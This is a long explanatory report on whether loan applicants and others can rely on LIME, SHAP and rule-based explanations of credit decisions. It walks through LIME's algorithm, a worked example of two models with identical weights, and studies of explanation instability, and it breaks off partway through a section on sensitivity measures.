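# Can users rely on LIME and other local feature attributions? A comparison with rule-based justifications

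## Credit decisions, explanations and what it means to rely on one

A local feature attribution explains one decision by a machine-learning model. It gives each feature, or piece of information the model used, a number for its share in the result. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the best-known methods for producing these numbers. Lenders are particularly interested in such attributions because they must explain their credit decisions under both US and European law, though the requirements differ.

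A hypothetical applicant takes home $24,000 a year and asks a lender for $10,000. Her credit report shows a $600 phone bill that the phone company passed to a debt collector fourteen months ago. The lender's model puts her chance of repaying at 71%. The lender approves only applicants above 80%, so it refuses her, and she wants to know why. Her two weak points are ordinary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes sample refusal letters for lenders in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, and the checklist of reasons there includes both "Collection action or judgment" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

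### What the model takes in and gives out

A credit score predicts how someone will behave as a borrower, for instance how likely she is to repay on time. The CFPB's *What is a credit score?* lists the usual factors: how she has paid her bills, what she owes, how many loan accounts she has and how old they are, how much of her available credit she uses, what new credit she has applied for, and whether a debt of hers has gone to collection and how long ago. Income is not on the list, and myFICO, the consumer site of the company behind the widely used FICO score, confirms that earnings do not enter that score. According to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, most lenders consider the score alongside other information, such as the income an applicant declares. So if the lender uses a score of this type, the applicant's low income can count against her only through the lender's own model.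 The phone bill may count twice, once in the score and once as an entry on her credit report.

The lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, express the decision in symbols. Let x be the features the lender has on record, p̂(x) the estimated probability of repayment, and τ the lender's threshold. The lender approves if p̂(x) > τ and refuses otherwise. Here p̂(x) is 0.71 and τ is 0.80, so the lender refuses.

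The lender sets the threshold by deciding how much risk to take. If the model's estimates are right, 71 of every 100 applicants with her estimate would have repaid, but the lender turns all 100 away. An explanation of the model can account for the 0.71, but feature weights don't explain why the lender chose 0.80.

Simple scoring systems are easy to read. The CFPB's sample letter for credit scoring describes a system that assigns a numerical value to each item of information on an application. Anyone with the table of points can look up how many points an applicant loses for a collection account, and in a plain points system that number is the same for everyone. A neural network has no such table. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes how the network passes its inputs through many layers of multiplications and non-linear transformations,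 so that one prediction can involve millions of multiplications. The inputs interact along the way, so a collection account may lower the score a great deal when the credit history is short and hardly at all when it is long. In that case, no single number describes its effect.

Rules can also be hard to follow simply because there are too many of them. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI in banking, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite the view that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes. On that view, even a decision tree, which is a branching series of if-then questions, becomes unreadable if it is large enough.

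Methods such as LIME therefore do not examine the inside of the model. They are post hoc, meaning that they are applied after the model has been trained. They are also model-agnostic, so they work on any model, because they only give it inputs and record its outputs. Finally, they are local, which means they explain one prediction, such as the applicant's 71%. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, and it can differ from a local one without either being wrong. For example, income may have the most influence across all applicants even if the phone bill decides this case.

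Being able to explain any model is convenient, but *Methods Overview* points out that an attribution is itself a kind of model on top of the one it explains. It can therefore be wrong about a correct model or accurate about a flawed one.

### Three answers the applicant could get

Suppose first that the lender sends her feature weights. The letter might read: "Your collection account lowered your estimated chance of repayment by 14 points and your income lowered it by 9, while four years in the same job raised it by 3." LIME gets its weights by fitting a simple model, the local surrogate, to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of her application. SHAP, the other widely used family of attribution methods, divides the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence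 In Law*, gives a blunter example, in which an applicant's age of 55 accounts for 40% of a rejection. Such explanations show her which features raised or lowered the estimate and by how much, but not how much she would have to earn to get the loan or whether a collection account *ought* to count against anyone.

The lender could instead send a rule that describes the model: "When an application like yours shows a collection account less than two years old and an income under $25,000, our model refuses it 97 times in 100, whatever else the application contains." Anchors, a method from the researchers who developed LIME, produces such rules. The 97% is the share of altered copies of her application, among those that meet both conditions, that the model still refuses.

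A legal justification would be different again: "Our lending terms require that your income cover your regular expenses and the instalments on the new loan. Your bank statements show $2,000 a month coming in and $1,850 going out. The instalment would be $320, which would leave you $170 short every month, so the terms do not allow us to make this loan." According to Górski, such an answer must contain the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that bear on it, and an argument connecting the two that both the applicant and a supervisory body can follow.

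A rule that describes a model's decision and a rule that justifies it can both take the form "if these conditions hold, refuse", so they are easy to confuse. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish anchors, which give feature values sufficient for the model's decision, from what they call reason rules, which give feature values that are actually sufficient to warrant the decision. People get reason rules wrong as well. Many would think a very high salary sufficient for a loan, although heavy debts or an unstable job history may outweigh it.

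A rule can describe a model's decisions accurately without justifying them. If a lender's past data contained many defaults from one postcode, the model might learn to refuse everyone who lives there. The rule "If the applicant lives in this postcode, the model refuses" might then hold in 100 cases out of 100. The more accurate such a rule is, the worse it looks for the lender. It gives no reason for refusing a resident who has always paid her bills, and in the European Union it would be hard to reconcile with a directive that, as Górski quotes it, ties the assessment to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances.

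A justification can also fail to explain what the model did. The one above never mentions the phone bill, although in the example the model gave it more weight than anything else. If the application would have failed on the income test alone, the letter gives a true ground for refusing it. But an applicant who finds better-paid work and applies again may still be refused.

Sometimes the rule a system applies and the bank's lending standard coincide, at least in part. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper et al., 2021) reports that banks used AI for consumer credit alongside older systems of written business rules, and that the lending standards themselves explained most refusals. When the system simply applies the bank's written policy, a description of the system already cites that policy. The remaining questions are whether the policy is lawful and whether the bank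 has the facts right.

### From trust to appropriate reliance

Relying on an explanation means acting on it, which a person can do without trusting it much. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. The applicant may think very little of the lender and still pay off the phone bill first because the letter listed it first.

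The goal is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. More reliance is not always better, because people can over-rely by accepting wrong advice as well as under-rely by rejecting right advice. Researchers need two numbers to measure this, so *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates how often people follow the AI when it is correct from how often they override it when it errs. Suppose a loan officer always follows the model's decision, and the model is right three times in four. The officer is then also right three times in four, without exercising any judgement. Only the second number shows this, because it is zero for an officer who never overrides the model.

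When a decision comes with an explanation, a person can accept or reject each separately. The lender's refusal might be right even if the weights in the explanation are wrong. So "can she rely on it?" is too coarse to test, and it helps to break it into five questions.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the lender runs the explanation procedure again, either on the same application or after changing the applicant's income by a few dollars. If the application and the model are the same in both runs, any difference comes from the explanation procedure. If the phone bill is first on the list today and income is first tomorrow, the applicant cannot tell which to work on.

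An explanation can match the model in two senses, fidelity and faithfulness. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the model's on a stated set of inputs. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model's behaviour is true. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, because a surrogate could reproduce the model's outputs by using income when the model in fact uses another feature that rises and falls with income. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness either, since a procedure can return the same false answer every time.

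The applicant probably cares most about what would change the decision. A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would have reversed the outcome, such as "With an income of $31,000 you would have got the loan." The lender can check this by editing the application and rerunning the model. But the applicant may need more than a different output. Freiesleben and colleagues use the word "recourse" for steps that change both the decision and the fact behind it, so that she gets the loan and then repays it. Closing an old card might lift her estimate past 80% without making her any more able to pay.

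The fourth question is whether the explanation helps a person spot a wrong decision. A decision can be wrong in several ways. The applicant might have repaid the loan, which nobody can observe on the day of the decision. The model's estimate might be too low for people with her features, perhaps 71 in 100 repaying when 85 do. Or the phone bill might belong to another woman with the same name. To test this, researchers can take decisions whose errors they already know, show them to people with and without the explanation, and count how often people accept the right ones and overturn the wrong ones.

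The last question is whether the explanation gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision. A loan officer with the authority to override the model can act on a suspicion of error, but the applicant has to persuade someone else, and needs evidence that the lender would have to answer. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A person seeking recourse takes the decision as correct and tries to change her situation, while a person contesting it starts from the presumption that the lender may have got it wrong. To support a contest, the explanation must let her oblige the lender, under its own standards or the law, to reverse or at least reopen the decision. An experiment can settle only part of whether it does, and the rest is a matter of argument about what the standards require.

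### Who is relying, and for what

A credit applicant needs an explanation of her own case that she can understand and use to change or dispute the outcome. She sees one letter and cannot query the model herself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual explanation may suit a lay reader better than a technical account.

A loan officer must decide case by case whether to follow the model, so the fourth question is the most pressing for them. But often no officer is involved. Upstart, a US company whose AI models are used by more than 100 banks and credit unions, said in February 2026 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart.

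Unstable explanations are a much smaller problem for a model developer than for an applicant, who might lose a loan because of one. The developer can spend an afternoon running an explanation thousands of times, averaging the results, and checking any odd weight against the model itself. At one of the banks that Kuiper and colleagues studied, developers counted as the most important audience for explanations of the consumer-credit model. Regulators, like developers, care about the model's global behaviour, because they want to know whether it is sound and whether it discriminates across all applicants. They also have to judge whether the explanations a lender sends out are true, so fidelity and faithfulness concern them more than recourse does.

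Górski concludes from differences like these that no single explanation can serve every audience, and that applicants given the output of a developer's tool may have nothing to act on. The lender also has a conflict of interest, because it produces an explanation that the applicant may want to use against it. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision makers often have little incentive to supply such evidence.

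## How LIME turns a prediction into feature weights

LIME began as a method for text and images. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply enough around one case for a local surrogate to imitate it. Their software package also handles tables, such as a lender's records of applicants. The steps below follow its defaults for tables, using the loan applicant from the previous section.

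### From an application to a list of weights

LIME first recodes the application as a set of yes-or-no features. The package divides each numerical feature into four bins, each containing about a quarter of the lender's past applicants. If the lowest income bin ends at $28,000, the applicant's $24,000 income falls into it, and LIME replaces the figure with a feature that is 1 for any income in that bin and 0 for any other income. A categorical feature, such as "has a collection account", becomes 1 for the same value as hers and 0 for a different one. The applicant therefore has a 1 for every feature.

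Recoding discards information. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that two people who fall into the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. This holds even if the model gives them quite different scores.

LIME then draws 5,000 perturbations by default. For each one, it picks a bin or category for every feature, in proportion to how common that value is in the training data, and then picks a number within each bin. Because it draws each feature separately, it can produce a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. It also draws from the whole range of past applicants, not just people like her. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the resulting sample as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, which the later weighting by distance has to counterbalance.

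Third, LIME runs the model on every perturbation and records its output, here the estimated probability of repayment. This step takes little computation for many models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

Next, LIME gives each perturbation a weight that falls with its distance from the applicant. The 2016 paper uses an exponential kernel:

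π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the applicant, z is a perturbation, D is the distance between them and σ is the kernel width. The LIME package takes the square root of this expression, which changes σ² to 2σ². According to its documentation, the default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. After recoding, D² is the number of features on which the perturbation differs from the applicant.

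The default kernel only mildly reduces the weight of perturbations that are far from the original input. With 20 features, a perturbation that differs on one of them gets a weight of 0.96, and one that differs on all 20 still gets 0.41. The second figure is the same for any number of features, because the default width grows with the number. A much narrower kernel causes other problems. Garreau and von Luxburg show that all the feature weights shrink towards zero as the width does, and in a model trained on wine data they found a feature whose weight changed sign as they varied the width.

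LIME now looks for a simple model g that imitates the complex model f on the weighted perturbations. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as one minimisation:

explanation(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The loss L sums the squared differences between the two models' outputs, giving more weight to nearby perturbations. The complex model takes the perturbation z in its original form, while the simple model takes only z′, the row of ones and zeros. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the paper's main version, it is infinite if g uses more than K features and zero otherwise, which limits g to K features.

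Finding the best K features exactly is too slow, so the original method selects them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares. For tables, the package by default fits a model to all the features and keeps up to ten with the largest weights. It then fits the final weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with 5,000 perturbations and a reasonable kernel width, the penalty makes virtually no difference.

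LIME outputs a list of feature weights, such as "income ≤ $28,000: −0.09". Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for the value that each weight approaches as the number of perturbations grows. For a wide kernel, it simplifies to the model's average output over perturbations that keep the feature, minus its average output over those that change it. The −0.09 then means that among thousands of altered applications, those in her income bin scored 0.09 lower on average than the rest. Her own score would not necessarily rise by 0.09 if she earned more.

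In some cases, LIME's weights behave as one would hope. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the model being explained is linear, each feature's LIME weight is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature, though the proportionality factor can be zero if the explained instance falls in a bin in the middle of the feature's range. They also prove that a feature the model ignores gets zero weight, apart from sampling noise.

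For text, the yes-or-no features record whether each word is present, and LIME perturbs a document by deleting words. For images, they record whether each patch of similar neighbouring pixels is visible or greyed out. By default, text uses cosine distance and a kernel width of 25, while images use a kernel width of 0.25 and only 1,000 perturbations. In text, a 0 means the word has been deleted, but a loan applicant always has some income, so in a table a 0 for income stands for a mixture of all the other incomes she might have had.

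### Two models with the same weights

Averages of this kind can hide how features combine. For example, two models might look only at whether an applicant has a collection account and whether she has a low income. Model A refuses her only if she has both problems, while Model B refuses her if she has either. Our applicant has both, so both models refuse her.

The table shows each model's decisions, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and the predictions of the best-fitting simple model. We assume that LIME samples the four possible combinations equally often and gives them equal weight.

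| Problems in the altered application | Model A | Simple model for A | Model B | Simple model for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Collection account only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Low income only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Because the combinations are balanced, the least-squares weight of the collection account is the average output with the account minus the average output without it. Under model A, that is (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Under model B, it is (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives low income a weight of 0.5 under both models.

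So the applicant would read "collection account 0.5, low income 0.5" under either model. But under model A she can get approved by fixing either problem, while under model B she must fix both. A rule would show this difference, because it would join the two conditions with "and" for one model and "or" for the other.

The quality of the fit doesn't distinguish A from B either. Each simple model is off by exactly 0.25 in every row, so both have an R² of two thirds, the usual measure of how much of the variation a fitted model captures. But the intercept, the constant to which the weights are added, is −0.25 for A and +0.25 for B. With the intercept and a cut-off of 0.5, a reader could recover all four decisions under both models. The package computes an intercept but leaves it out of its list of features and weights, and a letter modelled on that list would omit it too.

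With the distance kernel added, the feature weights depend on p, the weighted share of perturbations in which a feature keeps the applicant's value. We assume p is the same for both features. Model A refuses a share p of the perturbations that keep the collection account and none of the rest, because it refuses only when the low income is kept too. The collection account's weight is therefore p − 0 = p. Model B refuses every perturbation that keeps the collection account and a share p of the rest, so the weight is 1 − p.

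If a quarter of past applicants have each problem, the package's default width for two features (about 1.06) makes p 0.34. Both features then get a weight of 0.34 under model A and 0.66 under model B. With a width of 0.5, p rises to 0.71, and the two features still get equal weights, now 0.71 under model A and 0.29 under model B. A developer who knows p can tell from the weights which model is in use, but an applicant who doesn't know p can't, because weights around 0.7 could come from model A with a width of 0.5 or from model B with the default width.

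The weights are no longer equal if one problem is more common than the other, which is arguably worse. Suppose 25% of past applicants have a low income but only 10% have a collection account, and the kernel is so wide that distance hardly matters. Under model A, the weight of each feature equals the share of perturbations that keep the *other* one, so the collection account gets 0.25 and low income gets 0.10. Under model B, the weights are 0.75 and 0.90, so low income ranks first. Neither model treats either problem as more serious, so the ranking comes entirely from how common the two problems are among past applicants.

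### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP divides the whole gap between the model's output for the applicant and a baseline output among the features. Its weights therefore add up to that gap, whereas LIME's need not add up to any particular total. If the weights in the previous section's sample letter (−14, −9 and +3 points) were SHAP values and covered every feature that mattered, their sum of −20 would put the applicant's 71% 20 points below a baseline of 91%.

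SHAP adds the applicant's values to the baseline one at a time. A feature's share is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders. With a baseline applicant who has neither problem, model A's decision changes only when the second problem is added, and model B's changes when the first is added. Each problem comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so each gets 0.5 in both models. SHAP with this baseline therefore can't separate the two models any better than LIME can.

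The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. If we instead compare the applicant with someone who has the same low income but no collection account, the collection account now gets 1 and income gets 0 under model A. Under model B both get 0, because the model would also refuse the baseline applicant, so there is no difference between the predictions to divide. The right comparison depends on what the applicant wants to know. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

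SHAP programs often average over a set of background cases as the baseline. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The interventional version, which the common programs KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP use, draws replacement values without regard to the features it has kept, so like LIME it can create unlikely applicants. The conditional version tries to draw only values that fit the ones it has kept, which requires a good estimate of how all the features vary together. The two can give very different answers when features are strongly correlated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that a feature's Shapley value is underdetermined unless whoever reports it also says how they filled in the missing features.

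LIME and SHAP differ less in how they compute attributions than in the questions they answer. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), showed that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if it uses one particular kernel, and they named this method Kernel SHAP. They derived the kernel from three conditions they wanted attributions to meet, including that the shares add up to the prediction, whereas LIME's kernel is a heuristic choice. Kernel SHAP also works without LIME's bins, so it compares her exact income with the incomes in the background data.

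### What the 2016 paper tested

Ribeiro and colleagues said that LIME could explain any classifier "in an interpretable and faithful manner". They tested it on text and images, not on tabular data such as loan records.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose workings were already known. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words per review. The score was the share of those words that appeared in LIME's explanation. LIME scored above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews, and did better than the rival methods. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the features a model uses, but much weaker evidence that its weights are accurate, because the test didn't measure them. LIME's explanations of models A and B would both score 100%, since each names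 both features.

Other experiments tested whether explanations help people judge a model. In one, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was more accurate on held-out posts, 94.0% against 88.6%, but it relied on patterns unrelated to the topic, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. On new web pages it was only 57.3% accurate, against 69.0% for the second. Workers who saw explanations usually picked the second classifier, and they did so more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning improved the first classifier by marking words for deletion over three rounds, each of which took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

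In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. Afterward, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

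The change is large, but the experiment was small and had no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations. It also didn't include a good classifier, so we can't tell whether students learned to rely on classifiers appropriately or would have lost trust after seeing any explanation. The students could recognise the problem because everyone knows that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf, whereas a loan applicant who reads that her income counted against her has no similar knowledge to tell her whether the model is wrong.

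"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges some limits. A linear explanation may fail if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and patches of an image can't explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". The paper suggests measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result. It also describes LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", which later researchers disputed.

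### Which steps later versions changed

By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the LIME paper, and many of them proposed fixes to the method. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) compared 48 variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and sorted them by the part of the procedure each one changes. The examples below come from their survey.

| Part of the procedure | Examples of changes |
|---|---|
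| Making the features | LIME-SUP first partitions the data with a decision tree; DSEG-LIME cuts images into more meaningful segments |
| Drawing the perturbations | DLIME uses neighbouring cases from the training data; US-LIME concentrates on perturbations near the decision boundary; S-LIME estimates how many perturbations a stable answer needs |
| Weighting and fitting | OptiLIME searches for the best kernel width; BayLIME adds prior knowledge; QLIME fits a quadratic model and LIMEtree fits trees |
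| Presenting the result | Anchors and LORE give if-then rules |

About 30 of the 48 change how LIME draws its perturbations, which suggests that researchers thought sampling was the main problem. Only about a dozen change what the user sees. Better sampling should help when explanations vary from run to run or rely on applicants who could not exist. But it would not help the applicant facing model A or model B. In that example, LIME had already used every possible combination, so there was no sampling error, and the explanation failed because of its form.

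A richer simple model can help there. With an added term for having both problems at once, the fit becomes exact: model A gets 0 for each problem and 1 for the combination, and model B gets 1 for each problem and −1 for the combination. But the explanation is harder to read, since few applicants would know how to interpret a combination weight of −1. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) go further by replacing the linear model with a decision tree that they then fine-tune as a neural network. They report a closer match to the complex model on several tabular datasets, with more computation.

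It is hard to say which variant a lender should prefer. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them, and many papers compared their new variant only with the original LIME. Authors also tended to choose measures that confirmed the improvement they claimed.

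## Why LIME gives different answers for the same case

Suppose the applicant asks the lender twice why it refused her. On Monday the phone bill has the largest weight, and on Tuesday her income does. There are three likely causes. LIME may have drawn a new set of random perturbations. Her record may have changed slightly, for example because the lender corrected her income by a few dollars. Or the lender may have retrained its model overnight, and the new model predicts equally well but uses the features differently.

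Any difference between the two lists is error if only the perturbations have changed. But if her record or the model has changed, an accurate explanation may have to change too.

### A new draw of perturbations

Each LIME weight is an estimate from a sample. An estimate from 5,000 perturbations differs by a random amount from the fixed value that an unlimited number would give. Some perturbations happen to push the estimate up and others push it down, and these errors cancel out better as the number of perturbations grows. The typical size of the remaining error, called the standard error, is s/√n, where n is the number of perturbations and s depends mainly on how much the model's outputs vary. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many perturbations.

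Errors in the weights are more likely to change the ranking of features when the weights are close. Suppose the applicant's weights would settle at −0.10 for the collection account and −0.09 for income, and the gap between them has a standard error of 0.01 with 5,000 perturbations. Income then ranks first in about 16% of runs, and two runs rank different features first 27% of the time. With 20,000 perturbations, income ranks first in 2% of runs. But if the true gap were 0.001, the lender would need two million perturbations to get down to 2%.

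Small sampling errors affect the explanation more when LIME has to choose a short list of features. The original method chooses them with lasso. A standard algorithm for lasso starts with no features, adds the one most strongly correlated with the model's outputs, and raises its weight until a second feature correlates just as strongly with whatever is still unexplained. It then adds the second feature and adjusts both weights until a third correlates as strongly, and so on. Because each step adds the feature with the strongest correlation, however small its lead, a tiny sampling error can decide which feature enters. Each addition changes what is left to explain, so the error can also affect which features enter later.

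Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, show this with a simple linear function, x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, using three independent features and no noise. They ran lasso repeatedly on 1,000 random points. In about 20% of runs, x₃ entered before x₂, so a two-feature explanation would have left out x₂, the more important of the two. LIME's default for tables doesn't use lasso, but it still keeps only the ten largest weights, so a sampling error can swap the tenth feature for the eleventh.

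Their main demonstration used a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 features each. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell benign from malignant tumours, picked one test case at random, and had LIME explain it 100 times, using 1,000 perturbations and five features each time. LIME chose only three features consistently, and the order of those three varied.

In a further 20 runs on a single case, Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear on either list. The same two features always took the top two places, but pairs of runs agreed on which came first only 61% of the time, as would happen if one feature led in 15 runs and the other in five. For the full lists of five features, the index averaged 0.59, a little below the 0.67 for two lists that share four features.

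This example looks worse than ordinary use of LIME for two reasons. The researchers used a fifth of the package's default number of perturbations, which more than doubles the standard error, and the case was less stable than most. Across 50 test cases, agreement averaged 0.90 on the first feature and 0.80 on the list of five. But agreement was much lower for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 features measured at 24 points in time), averaging 0.54 on the first feature and 0.34 on the list of five.

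### Measuring the variation

A lender can check for this instability by running LIME several times on the same application. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two scores for this check, both from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs choose the same features. For every pair of runs, it takes the number of features they share, divides by the number of features in each explanation, and averages the results. For example, three runs for the applicant might give these lists:

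| Run | Features in the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Collection account, income, card balance |
| 2 | Collection account, income, time in job |
| 3 | Collection account, card balance, recent loan applications |

Runs 1 and 2 share two of three features, as do runs 1 and 3, while runs 2 and 3 share only one. The VSI is the average of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which is 5/9, or 56 out of 100. If LIME picked three of 20 features at random in each run, the index would still average 15 rather than zero.

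The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature gets the same weight in each run. Each run gives a 95% confidence interval for the feature's weight, and the feature's score is the percentage of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap. The CSI is the average of these scores over all the features. Suppose three runs gave the collection account intervals of −0.16 to −0.12, −0.13 to −0.09 and −0.11 to −0.07. The first and last don't overlap but the other two pairs do, so this feature would score 67%.

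Neither index measures everything the applicant cares about. The VSI ignores order, so her Monday and Tuesday letters would score 100 if they listed the same features in any order. A procedure with few perturbations and very uncertain weights can still score well on the CSI, because wide intervals overlap easily.

Visani and colleagues tried the indices on 56,311 records from several Italian financial institutions. They trained a boosted-tree model, a sequence of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They then ran LIME ten times on one good payer whom the model had classified correctly, using seven features in each explanation. With a suitable kernel width and ridge penalty, both indices were high. With poorly chosen settings, the explanations varied so much between runs that the researchers considered them very hard to trust. The check took about 10 to 12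 seconds on a laptop, so a lender could easily run it before sending a letter.

How much LIME's explanations vary also depends on the model being explained. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, used LIME on two neural networks for energy systems. One detected faults in a power grid from six current and voltage readings, with 99% accuracy. The other predicted the energy use of buildings from features such as age, floor area and type, and accounted for about 67% of the variation. The researchers measured stability by repeating each explanation ten times with different random seeds and calculating how far LIME's weights were from their average.

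LIME was very consistent on fault detection and more variable on energy use, especially for buildings near the boundaries between building types. Nanduri and colleagues say this is because the fault detector is smooth and nearly linear over most of its range, whereas energy use depends on building type in a very non-linear way. If a straight line fits the model well, almost any sample of perturbations leads to the same line. The paper also reports a stability score of 0.998 for fault detection, but that score is for SHAP and measures the effect of small changes in the input.

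### What the remedies cost

More perturbations reduce sampling error, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, works this out during the run. Whenever lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be their correlations with the unexplained part of the output, and v the variance of the difference between the two for a single perturbation. The method accepts the leader if

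ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z · √(2v/n)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The 2 is there because the test is about whether the same feature would lead again in a repeat run, and the repeat would have a sampling error of its own. If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates how many perturbations would settle the matter and starts again with that number. For instance, if the lead is only 0.8 times the square-root term with 1,000 perturbations, it needs about 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or 4,200.

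The procedure could go on forever if two features were equally important, so the user sets a maximum number of model runs for each explanation. With a maximum of 10,000, S-LIME got perfect agreement on the first four places in the breast-cancer case, but 0.85 on the full list of five because two features were nearly tied for last place. Across the 50 cases, agreement on the full list rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. Sepsis needed a maximum of 100,000 runs per patient.

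Another remedy is to stop sampling. DLIME clusters the training data and fits the surrogate to real cases near the one being explained, so the same case always gets the same explanation. But an applicant with an unusual combination of features may have few real neighbours, and the surrogate may then fit the model badly, as Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out in *OptiLIME*. The method also needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. And the lender's past applicants are partly a matter of chance, so a different set could have produced a different explanation.

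*OptiLIME* tunes the kernel width. A narrow kernel gives real weight to only a few perturbations close to the case, and the slope of a line fitted to a few closely spaced points can change a good deal from one draw to the next. A wide kernel makes the line more stable by using points that are more spread out, but a curved model looks less like a straight line over a wider range, so fidelity falls. Visani and colleagues confirmed both trends on a simple curve. In their method, the user chooses a minimum fidelity, such as an R² of 0.9, and the algorithm searches for the widest kernel that reaches it.

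They tested this on a model that predicts the risk of death, trained on health records from 14,407 people. Of the two people they examined, one required a narrower kernel to reach an R² of 0.9, which made that person's explanation less stable. The two searches took 123 and 147 seconds, far longer than an ordinary LIME explanation.

Users can always get more stability by accepting lower fidelity, but the surrogate then reflects the model's average behaviour more and the individual case less. LIME's default kernel for tables is already wide, as the previous section showed, so an explanation that uses it may be stable partly because it is not very local. Stability also doesn't show that the surrogate fits the model.

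### A small change in the case

A small change in the applicant's record can change LIME's explanation a lot if it moves her into a different bin. Suppose the lender's model gives average repayment estimates of 0.72, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.83 to perturbations in the four income bins, from lowest to highest. With a wide kernel, the weight of an income bin is roughly the average estimate inside it minus the average outside it. An applicant who earns $27,900 is in the lowest bin, so her income gets a weight of 0.72 − 0.81 = −0.09. If she earned $28,100, she would be in the second bin, and the weight would be almost zero (0.79 − 0.787). The extra $200 would remove income from her list of problems, even if the model's estimate for her hardly changed.

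Sometimes, though, a small change in the input does change the model's behavior. A decision tree might treat everyone below $25,000 one way and everyone above it another, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. Instability is a fault in the explanation only if the explanation changes more than the model's behavior does.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, measured sensitivity to small changes on three business datasets, including German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. They took 100 test cases at a time, made 20 altered copies of each, and explained all of them with the same trained model. To make each copy, they added random noise to the numerical features, with a standard deviation of 3% of each value. They did not change categories such as credit history and loan purpose, so the noise affected only 7 of the 20 features in German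 Credit.

The algorithm, as described, adds the noise after rescaling the data. If the rescaling subtracts the average, as is usual, 3% of the rescaled value is tiny for anyone close to average, so the test is milder than "3% noise" suggests.

Their score, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), is

CIES = 1 − (average change in the attributions) / (size of the original attributions)

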